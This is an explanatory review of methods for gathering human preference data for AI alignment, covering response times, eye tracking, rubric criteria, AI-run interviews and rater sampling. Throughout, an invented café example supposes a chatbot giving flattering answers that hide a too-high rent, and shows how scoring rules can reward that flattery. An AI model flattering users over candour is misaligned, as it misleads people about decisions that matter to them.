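When raters differ, a reward model that pools weak and strong preferences can favour an answer with a lower average score. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average score difference in an anonymous crowd, even if each person answers only once. The method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, then averages the results. Only one smooth weighting gives the right average however much people differ. With the barrier at 1, the weight is 9 for a choice made after 0.1 time units, about 1 after 0.5, 0.16 after 1, and almost nothing after 2. The method also estimates the barrier from the data, mainly the shortest times.

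In simulations, the error of the choice-only estimate stopped shrinking as the sample grew, while the error of the estimate that also used response times kept falling. The next test used real response times from 98 people who had made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. It tried to recover the group's average trade-off between money and waiting from anonymous samples of these choices. With 5,000 choices, the estimate using response times pointed about 4 degrees away from the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone (a cosine similarity of about 0.998 against 0.993 to 0.994). The gain was real but small, and comparing two sums of money is much simpler than comparing two paragraphs of advice.

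The estimate depends on everyone having the same barrier. If the people who like candour are also hastier, their quick choices will look like strong preferences and bias the average towards candour. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time, and discuss adjustments for this.

A new user's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a language model a few of the new person's choices as examples and have it predict the next choice, without retraining. They prove that a simplified one-layer version, given choices alone, stays wrong about some people however many examples it gets, and that adding response times fixes this. The obstacle is how the simplified model combines the examples, since an ordinary logistic regression on enough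 of one person's choices would recover that person's preferences under the paper's own assumptions. The proof therefore doesn't support the paper's description of the problem as a limit on what choices can reveal.

Sun and colleagues took their human data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Response times raised accuracy for people outside the training data from 63.1 to 70.5 percent with 16 examples, but only from 58.1 to 60.5 percent with 4. In simulations, response times greatly improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of rater (from 69 to 88 percent for the language model GPT-2) but slightly lowered it on familiar ones. The method averages choices and times over several people who share the same preferences, so a developer would first have to know who those people are. Sun and colleagues concede that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

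### Real times from people rating chatbot answers

None of these four tests used times from people reading a chatbot's answers, but *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports one that did. Its method assumes only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as one rater's answers about texts of similar length. It therefore doesn't need the drift-diffusion model. The method sorts each group by response time and trains the reward model to reproduce that order, so that the fastest choice gets the largest score difference. It also trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one in every comparison. When a group has only one comparison, this reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

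On simulated data, which included response times generated by a drift-diffusion model and raters of varying speed, the method matched Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 percent as much data. Shuffling the times removed much of the benefit, as expected if the times carried real information.

The real data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four of them judging each pair. Response times did not help on this data. Two other signals did better when Kaufmann and colleagues used them in the same ranking method. Using agreement among the four raters raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points, and reached the ordinary method's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Using the raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

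Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times failed because MultiPref's raters, besides choosing, marked the strength of their preference, judged several qualities separately and wrote justifications, all of which lengthened the recorded times. If that is right, a cleaner measurement might still work, but the most relevant test so far is negative. Although agreement among raters succeeded, it can't replace measuring how strongly an individual holds a preference, since four people can agree on a preference that each of them holds only weakly.

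### Slow readers, long answers and interruptions

Even if the timer starts and stops at the right moments, response times for text depend on how fast people read. Suppose each café answer has 150 words (again an invented figure). Someone who reads 300 words a minute needs a minute for both, and someone who reads 200 needs a minute and a half. That 30-second difference could easily exceed any difference due to preference. People also form opinions as they read, so reading and deciding probably can't be neatly separated for long answers. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks.

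The five methods deal with these problems in different ways:

| Method | Differences between people | Differences in text length | Lapses of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Estimates each person's preferences separately | Assumes a constant non-decision time for each person | Suggest eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Assumes shared scores | Treats non-decision time as known, with a loss that tolerates small mistakes | Cap very long times in one version |
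| Echenique and colleagues | Allows different scores but assumes a common barrier | Discuss an adjustment for non-decision time | No direct protection against careless fast clicks |
| Sun and colleagues | Averages over people with the same preferences | No separate correction | Averaging softens individual lapses |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Ranks times within each rater | Ranks times within groups of similar length | Uses only the order, so one extreme time can't dominate |

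Response times can misrepresent how strongly a rater prefers one answer. A rater who takes a phone call halfway through seems to have a weak preference, while one who clicks at random to finish sooner seems to have a very strong one. Under Echenique and colleagues' weighting, such a random click could outweigh dozens of thoughtful choices. Dropping the fastest choices would help, but it would also remove some made by people who really were sure. Li and colleagues look to eye tracking because response time alone can't distinguish these people from careless raters, and a camera can at least show whether someone looked at both answers.

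### Where people look before they choose

In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 30 people as they chose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. Each person made 60 choices, for 1,800 trials in all, and rated their confidence after each one. The eye tracker took 250 readings a second. Participants received $20.

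People took 11 seconds on average to choose an image. They looked at the images about equally until the last second or so, when their gaze moved towards the one they were about to choose. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at it about 80 percent of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade.

A simple statistical model predicted the choice with 75 percent accuracy from all the gaze data, but almost all of that came from the last place the person looked. Without the last look, accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Over a whole trial, people looked at the chosen image only slightly longer than at the other (2.30 seconds compared with 2.13). Gaze data is a poor replacement for asking people, as Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, because the signal is modest and its clearest part comes only a second before the person answers.

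Gaze predicted how sure people were better than response time did. The number of times people switched their gaze between the images separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66 percent accuracy. Response time was 58 percent accurate, barely better than the 55 percent from always guessing "not highly confident". The gap was smaller on another measure, the chance of ranking a confident trial above an uncertain one (0.70 for gaze against 0.66), so response time was still somewhat useful. Unsure people also switched more often per second, so the gaze result doesn't just reflect longer trials.

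Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using this signal to give confident judgments more weight in training, or to send uncertain pairs to a second rater. The second option seems safer because a filter with 66 percent accuracy would discard many good judgments. The uncertain cases may also include the close calls, like the café, where a developer most needs to know what people think.

Chatbot answers are harder to study than images because people have to read them. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people reading pairs of answers to 360 prompts from OASST1, a public collection of crowd-sourced chatbot conversations. Participants read the two answers one after the other and then picked the one they preferred. They spent about a fifth of a standard deviation longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones.

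This could mean that bad answers take more effort to understand. But the preferred answers were also much longer, and people may skim long texts. Word length can't explain the result, because the preferred answers used slightly longer words, which usually take more time to read. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original data set, not from the 24 readers, so the comparison doesn't directly link a reader's gaze to that reader's own choice. All the readers had at least a master's degree, which makes them an unusual sample.

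### Predicting gaze for large data sets

Using an eye tracker with every crowdworker is impractical, so *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) predicts eye movements from the text. Its system, GazeReward, starts with a model that other researchers trained on recordings of people reading English. For any new text, this model predicts measures such as how long a typical reader would look at each word. A small network converts the predictions into the numerical form that a language model uses for words. The reward model then receives both the text and the predicted gaze, and learns from ordinary preference labels.

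The best version raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, from 65.5 to 71.5 percent on OASST1 and from 53.3 to 62.4 percent on HelpSteer2, another set of rated answers. The gains appeared with two gaze predictors and three language models. But some of the most striking gains started from very low accuracy. On the RewardBench benchmark, a model based on Mistral 7B rose to 60 percent from 41 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

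These gains are hard to interpret. The predicted gaze depends only on the text, which the reward model already has, so it can't show what a particular rater felt. For the café pair, it would be the same for people who loved the flattery and people who found it irresponsible. It might still help by pointing the reward model to words that readers find difficult or important, but the recordings of real readers give some reason to doubt this. When OASST-ETC applied one of the same gaze predictors to its texts, the differences between preferred and rejected answers were weaker than in the real recordings, and they were no longer statistically significant for the answers on which participants had agreed unanimously.

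Some of the gain may also come from the altered training and not from gaze. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that their system has slightly more parameters than the baseline. Kaufmann and colleagues found that even random rankings of preference strength improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test data, though not on RewardBench 2. It would therefore be useful to compare any system like GazeReward with a version that uses shuffled gaze predictions.

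### What an online platform could record

A platform can easily record response times. Echenique and colleagues say that standard alignment data sets don't yet include them, although MultiPref shows that it can be done. MultiPref also shows that platforms should time the choice separately, starting when both answers are fully visible and stopping when the rater chooses, before any questions about reasons. The platform should also record the length of both answers and whether the rater switched to another window before choosing, because researchers need this information to correct for reading time and interruptions.

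A platform might be able to measure switches between answers without a camera by showing one answer at a time and counting how often raters press a button to go back and forth. Button presses may not mean the same thing as eye movements, since pressing a button takes more effort than glancing sideways, so a small study would have to record both and compare them. Measuring agreement between raters requires no new equipment, but several raters have to judge each pair, which multiplies the cost.

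Webcams are a middle option. The eye tracker in the image study was accurate to about three quarters of a degree, or 8 millimetres on the screen, but a webcam could be much less precise and still show which of the two images someone was looking at. Finding out which word someone is reading is far harder. Even with laboratory equipment, OASST-ETC had to correct gaze positions that drifted onto the wrong line of text. Detailed reading measures will probably stay in the laboratory for now, along with pupil size and skin conductance, which the same study also recorded.

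Privacy limits what platforms should record, even where the technology works. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that a company could use gaze to infer people's preferences without their knowledge and then manipulate them, and they call for explicit consent. People may also behave differently when they know a camera is tracking their eyes. Recording response times is less intrusive, but it can still reveal hesitation that a person did not choose to report. The methods differ in how much personal data they need. Kaufmann and colleagues need to know which answers came from the same rater to sort them, but can delete that information before training. The method from Echenique and colleagues needs no identifiers. GazeReward does not record the raters, but it relies on recordings of other people reading.

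## Collecting reasons through written criteria and interviews

Response times and gaze can hint at how strongly someone prefers an answer, but not why. Someone who picked the flattering café answer only because the candid one seemed too harsh would probably be happy with a gentler warning about the rent, and the simplest way to learn their reason is to ask them.

A reason also applies more widely than a pick, which concerns only one pair of answers. "Mention the rent first" applies to any answer to the café question, including those no model has written yet. But reasons are harder to use for training, because they come as prose, some of it vague, and training requires numbers.

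The most direct way to get numbers is to have an AI judge check answers against a rubric. The share of criteria an answer meets becomes a reward in training or a score in an evaluation. *RubricHub* (2026) used about 110,000 rubrics to train a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, which then beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. AI models wrote those rubrics, so the result supports the format but doesn't show that the rubrics match what people want. Developers can also keep reasons attached to comparisons as extra training data. *VISA* (2026) trains a model to rewrite answers to fit chosen values, using Community Alignment, a set of comparisons that includes people's explanations in their own words. Or a developer can use reasons to revise the written document that its models follow, as OpenAI tried in 2025.

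### Checking a specification against 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 invented prompts on contested matters, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, rated ready-made criteria and could add their own.

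OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the model on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably affected how the model read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

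OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording for the Spec. In one, a model read the rankings and explanations, drafted changes and kept those that improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But a researcher could not read everything in a much larger sample. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. It did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

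### Turning criteria into a score

The same sessions produced a public data set, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoVal*. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt on a scale from −10 to 10. Positive ratings meant "do this", negative ratings meant "avoid this", and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. Participants also added and rated their own criteria, which no one else rated. Language models then removed additions that were unclear, irrelevant, self-contradictory or not criteria ("I like this"). This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt.

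To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. The weight of a criterion is

$$\text{mean rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of raters}}$$

The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but only a little more, since 16 raters count just twice as much as one. With invented ratings for the café question, it works like this:

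| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out that the rent is too high | +6 | 16 | 12 | Meets it | Doesn't |
| Encourage the user | +2 | 16 | 4 | Doesn't | Meets it |
| Praise the idea for the café (added by a participant) | +10 | 1 | 10 | Doesn't | Meets it |
| Score | | | 26 | 12/26, or 46 percent | 14/26, or 54 percent |

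The flattering answer wins because one person added a criterion. Without it, that answer would lose 25 percent to 75 percent. People who write a criterion presumably care about it and rate it highly, and this design gives nobody else a chance to disagree. Hitzig and colleagues call their rule a simple prototype and published the raw ratings so that others could try a better one.

They tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Each person ranked three answers per prompt: the original favourite, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet up to three more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. In individual comparisons, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. Disagreement between people limits this figure, because a single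 score can't match conflicting preferences. If a pair splits people 60–40, as the café pair does, a score that favours the majority's choice will still be wrong for 40 percent of people. The scores put 75 percent of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The scores may do less well in ordinary use than in this test, because all three answers came from the same original and one had been tailored to the criteria. The figure was only 61 percent for the four answers from the first study, which OpenAI had generated to represent different viewpoints, even though participants had read those answers before writing their criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but criteria may work better for identifying an improved version of one answer than for choosing between points of view, as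 the café question requires.

Developers can inspect criteria, which is an advantage that a higher hit rate wouldn't capture. In one of the invented prompts, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5's "thinking" version met a criterion about expressing unconditional love, but its chat version did not. Anyone who thinks this criterion doesn't belong can delete it and see whether the ranking of the models changes, whereas clicks include nothing comparable to delete.

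### Cutting fifteen criteria to four

Fifteen criteria often conflict, and an answer that met them all would be far too long. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a short version, CoVal-core. Language models, with human review, reworded every criterion as something to aim for, merged duplicates and kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. Each criterion counts equally in this version, so the score doesn't reflect how strongly people felt about each one.

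Judged by prediction, the cut costs almost nothing. The short version ordered 76 percent of pairs correctly on the new answers (75 for the full set) and 58 percent on the original ones (61 for the full set). But the yardstick is the crowd's average ranking, in which minority views have already lost most of their influence, so it could hardly register their removal. The published examples give a better idea of what goes missing:

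| Prompt | Some of the full criteria | In the short version |
|---|---|---|
| Would a universal basic income help the US economy? | Stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming | Present pros and cons and let the user decide |
| Economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal | Include relevant Islamic context; avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked | Neither |
| How can a manager legally avoid hiring women? | State a clear moral objection; keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone | Neither |

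In the first row, the short version drops a condition, and with it the idea that evidence could settle the matter. In the other two, it drops the disagreement. The short version for the hiring prompt still includes a warning about legal penalties and a challenge to the stereotype, but a model trained on it would learn nothing about whether to reproach the manager. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, so a developer who wants to know where people disagree needs the full set. The short version is a more usable training target, though a model could still learn to address its four points superficially.

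### Reasons written by a model

Collecting explanations is slow, so *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent explanations for comparisons in Community Alignment made by people in the US, India, Brazil, France and Italy. For each comparison, the model received the person's choice, age group, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, and wrote a justification using five theories from psychology and cultural research, such as personality traits and moral foundations. *PALMs* then trained a separate model for each country to write such a justification before predicting which answer someone will prefer.

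They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched human data on personality, culture, values and morality. Adding invented reasons without the theories raised the score by 0.01 to 0.02. Using the theories raised it by a further amount that ranged from 0.015 in France to 0.09 in Italy.

Model-invented reasons can evidently improve predictions about a population, but they don't show why anyone made a particular choice. Dey and colleagues present them only as plausible explanations. If a young graduate picked the flattering café answer because she misread the other one, the model would still fluently explain her choice by her optimism. Community Alignment includes some people's real explanations, so a researcher could check how often the invented ones agree with them. Until someone does, developers should label the two kinds separately.

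### Interviews at the price of a survey

A written criterion such as "be respectful" does not specify what its author meant. An interviewer can ask the author, but skilled interviewers are expensive, so researchers have usually kept interview studies small. Anthropic (2025) introduced a cheaper substitute, Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts the interviews. Researchers set the goals and edit the questions Claude drafts. Claude then chooses follow-up questions based on each participant's answers and helps sort the transcripts into themes.

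The first test covered 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from a general range of jobs, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Each interview took 10 to 15 minutes. Sixty-five percent of participants described AI's role in their work as mainly collaborative, but in Anthropic's earlier analysis of real Claude conversations, only 47 percent of tasks were collaborative. The gap doesn't prove that participants misdescribed their use of AI, because the figures come from different groups and one counts people while the other counts tasks. Anthropic lists misdescription as one possible explanation and users reworking Claude's output after the chat ends as another.

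A much larger study followed in December 2025, when the company invited Claude.ai account holders to be interviewed over one week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. At 10 to 15 minutes each, the interviews would take one human interviewer seven to ten years of full-time work. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. A one-question survey would have recorded their answer as a wish for productivity.

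Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, found something similar when they had an AI interview 571 people in Germany about migration and then gave them a standard questionnaire. Groups with similar questionnaire results thought about migration in very different ways. Wuttke and colleagues imagine three people with the same anti-immigration score. One is worried about housing, one distinguishes "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration, and the third repeats a family view she has never examined. The third person's answer deserves different treatment from a developer, who couldn't identify it from a click.

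### Are these really interviews?

Nearly 98 percent of the professionals in Anthropic's interviews rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and almost as many felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts. However, *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) notes, in discussing its own questionnaire, that such ratings support claims about comfort and convenience, but not about the depth or accuracy of what people said.

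Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared human and AI interviewers more directly by randomly assigning 41 university students to a typed interview with either a trained non-expert or a small AI model running on the researchers' own computers. The interviews took about as long in both groups, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 percent more text. Coders found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students the study can't rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, and the researchers had to discard four interviews from the first day because the AI malfunctioned. The results are encouraging about how much material an AI interviewer can collect, but they provide little evidence about its depth. Wuttke and colleagues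 cite earlier work in which AI interviewers did about as well as student interviewers but got less rich material than experts. They also found that their own AI interviewer lost focus and asked too many questions when they switched to a newer model, so they kept the old one.

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object to AI interviewers in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, arguing that Anthropic collected qualitative data without doing qualitative research. In their view, a human interviewer picks up tone and demeanour and draws on personal experience. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt to a person with a similar background. A good interviewer also reflects on how their position affects what people tell them and reports this to readers, which the researchers say an AI can't do. Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers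 on The Conversation* quotes Cotter as saying that Anthropic seemed to misunderstand, or misconstrue, what qualitative research offers.

Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly. One commenter on the article agreed that AI can't fully replace human interviewers, but asked what researchers should do when a study needs thousands of interviews in dozens of languages. Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* defends AI against a separate open letter by qualitative researchers and does not discuss Anthropic's study.

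A developer can find out why people dislike the candid café answer without forming a deep human bond with each of them, and the realistic alternative to 80,000 AI interviews is 80,000 clicks. A stronger objection is that Claude was asking people about AI on behalf of Anthropic, which sells Claude, and also classified their answers. Some people may have softened their criticism. Anthropic acknowledges that the professionals it interviewed could have answered differently because they knew they were talking to an AI. They could also have been more candid. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites research in which people were more candid about sensitive topics with an anonymous digital interface than with a human interviewer. Having people and several companies' models interview comparable groups would show how much the choice of interviewer affects the answers.

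### Claude users and the American public

Anthropic ran a conventional survey, the Anthropic Public Record, at almost the same time as the large interview study and published the results in June (Anthropic, 2026). The results of the two studies seem to conflict on how many people worry that AI will take jobs.

| | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who don't use AI |
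| How they came to take part | Accepted an invitation open to account holders | Belonged to the polling company YouGov's online panel; quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity |
| Weighting | None reported for the main percentages | To census figures |
| Question about fears | Open: could AI develop in ways contrary to your vision or values? | A list of 20 harms, with a rating of worry for each |
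| Worried about jobs | 22 percent (25 percent in North America) | 64 percent |

Claude users may like AI more than other people do, especially those willing to spend 15 minutes discussing it, but that probably explains only part of the 39-point gap between the survey and the North American interviews. In the survey, 54 percent of Americans who use AI every day at work worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who don't use AI at all. This suggests that a sample made up entirely of daily users would have been only about 10 points below the public. People who accept an interview may be more enthusiastic than other daily users, but they would have to be very different to account for the other 29 points.

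How people were asked probably explains more. The survey listed "job loss" and counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried about it. Interviewees had to raise it themselves, after describing what they hoped AI would do for them. Other fears show a similar pattern. In the survey, 56 percent of Americans worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI and 52 percent about misinformation, while the closest categories in the worldwide interviews came to 16 and 14 percent. Neither study shows how many Americans are seriously worried about jobs. The studies' rankings agree more closely than their percentages. Jobs came first in the survey and second in the interviews, after unreliability.

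The survey's 0.6-point margin of error accounts only for random sampling error, and people who join online panels may still differ from the rest of the country despite the quotas and weights.

### What people don't mention

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short texts in which crowdworkers from PRISM, an international data set, described how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. Some of those who asked for truth wanted cited sources or expert consensus, while others wanted knowledge even if it is unpopular. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. Many attached conditions, such as "unless requested", which a choice between two answers can't express.

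The low numbers are easier to misread. Only 2 percent asked for privacy, and nobody mentioned democracy. But many of the other 98 percent probably care about privacy too, since 56 percent of Americans in Anthropic's survey wanted the government to act on it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale stress that an answer of about 40 words records what was on someone's mind, and that people may leave out things they take for granted. (This can't fully explain the results, because 22 percent asked for politeness, which chatbots already have plenty of.) They also warn that differences between groups may partly reflect what came to mind, and might vanish if researchers asked everyone about each value directly.

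In the café case, a developer might ask an open question about what a good answer should do and find that a fifth of people (an invented figure) mention the rent. The other four fifths might also be unhappy with an answer that ignored it, but the developer would have to show them "mentions the rent" and ask. Lists can instead suggest concerns that people didn't have before. Hitzig and colleagues say that their ready-made criteria may have influenced what participants wrote, because the two appeared together. It is safer to ask the open question first, show the list afterwards, and then have a fresh sample rate the best additions. The new ratings would also prevent one person's +10 from deciding whether the café answer should flatter.

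## Collecting ratings from thousands of people

A developer who wants a fresh sample of people to rate new criteria, or thousands of choices between the two café answers, can use a survey panel, hired raters or the product's existing users. These three groups take part for different reasons, and each leaves out different people.

### Panels, hired raters and product users

Survey companies such as YouGov keep lists of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires, usually in return for points worth a little money. They know their members' age, region and education, so they can invite a group that matches the country's population on those features. They can't invite anyone who never joined, which leaves out people who are rarely online and people who dislike surveys.

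Many hired raters find short tasks through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) paid Prolific participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Data-labelling companies hire people for longer stretches of work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) paid such workers $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Hired raters rarely include people who are uneasy with computers or don't want small paid jobs.

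A fixed fee per task rewards people who finish quickly, so researchers watch for carelessness. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had an AI model monitor their Prolific participants' chats and warn anyone who typed single words or kept pasting the same message. They removed anyone who received three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6 percent of participants. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) focus more on working conditions, and recommend practice rounds and short tasks because tired raters make more mistakes. Kirk and colleagues admit that they could not give participants any power over how companies' models behave, and that nothing guarantees raters a share of the profits.

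A large number of ratings can come from very few people. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's early public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, but only 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 each. The data therefore provides a lot of information about those annotators' taste but not much about other people's.

Product users aren't paid for their ratings. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers to the same question and asks which is better, and people may click to help or just to dismiss the request. These ratings leave out people who don't use the product and users who ignore the question. Volunteers can be an even narrower group. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey of 270 contributors to the OpenAssistant conversations, in which 89 percent of those who had joined through the chat service Discord were male, with a median age of 26.

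Users know their own situation. The person with the café plan knows whether they have savings to fall back on, whereas a hired rater has to guess. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider users the best judges of answers to their own questions, but note that users have no incentive to judge carefully. Companies also can't use the usual check of slipping in test questions with known answers, because users write the questions.

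Cai and Li propose to generate the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model. If careful people pick the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Someone who clicks at random has an attentiveness of 0 and picks the stronger model half the time. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70 percent of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their past picks, and the company trains only on picks from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filter improved training. The filter needs a fairly long record for each user, since a random clicker has a 17 percent chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times in ten comparisons.

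The filter can also discard ratings from careful users with unusual tastes. If the stronger model is also the more flattering one, a user who reads everything and always picks the candid answer will look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest sorting users into groups when their questions differ, but that wouldn't help here unless the company had some other way to tell taste from carelessness.

### How much the choice of people matters

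PRISM was an early attempt to find out whether people differ in what they want from a chatbot. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They matched the US and UK samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from AI in a survey, then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two related to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

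The ranking of the models depended on who was in the sample. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, models in the middle of the ranking kept changing places. Counting only people born in Africa moved Mistral 7B up seven places, and counting only those born in Asia moved Llama 7B down seven. Some of this may be chance, since a region needed only 20 participants to be included. OpenAI's GPT models also did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because Arena's visitors ask more about programming and already use chatbots, while 15 percent of PRISM's participants had never used a language model.

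They then used the ratings to simulate a small group picking one model for everybody, and calculated how well that model would suit the rest. In the US sample, representative groups of 100 people picked better models than representative groups of 10. Groups of 100 men picked models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 white participants did slightly better for the average American than representative groups did, but worse for non-white Americans, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the harm. No choice could please everybody, because even the most popular model won only 45 percent of the times it was shown.

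Petrova and colleagues' HUMAINE project recruited 23,404 Prolific participants in the US and the UK, in 22 overlapping groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models side by side, and every message went to both. After at least three turns, the participant chose a winner or a tie on five questions, including which model was better overall.

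Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second among younger people and tenth among older people.

The age gap may come from the topics people asked about rather than from different tastes. Participants in both studies chose their own topics, and PRISM's older participants asked more about elections and travel and less about relationships and finding a job. If a model is better at travel tips than at career advice, older people will rank it higher than younger people do, even if everyone judges answers the same way. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to have many people rate the same answers.

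Both papers list other gaps. PRISM is almost entirely in English, its participants are mostly white and Western, and 94 percent of those from the Middle East come from Israel. Some people may have rated a bad model highly because it was more fun to talk to, and participants' ratings didn't always match what they had said they wanted. HUMAINE covers only two countries and didn't recruit by gender, education or income. On trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of its comparisons ended in a tie, and Petrova and colleagues conclude that ordinary chats rarely give people a chance to judge these qualities. All three researchers work for Prolific, which makes money when developers decide they need more varied raters. They have published the data, so others can check the result.

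### When all the answers look alike

Even a perfect sample of people can choose only between the answers they are shown. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives a flattering answer to the café question 95 percent of the time. If a developer draws two answers independently, only 9.5 percent of pairs will contain one candid and one flattering answer. Of 10,000 clicks, about 9,050 will be choices between two flattering answers or two candid ones, which won't show whether people prefer flattery or candour.

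Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, looked for this problem in real models. They first had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on features such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, with four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, and the other three differed in the values they expressed. In some sets, one answer drew on religion and tradition, another took a secular view, and the third fell in between. Other sets contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security, which researchers on values call "survival" values.

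People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and an AI judge classified their answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that included only 41 percent of the human scores. This percentage is rough because each person's score came from about 14 requests across the two contrasts, while each model's score averaged every request, so chance alone would spread the human scores more. The main analysis also excluded every case where someone picked Llama's ordinary answer, though those people presumably found it good enough.

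A simpler count is more convincing. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included, on average across models, an answer expressing traditional values only 15 percent of the time and one expressing survival values 30 percent of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably help, because differently worded answers can express the same values.

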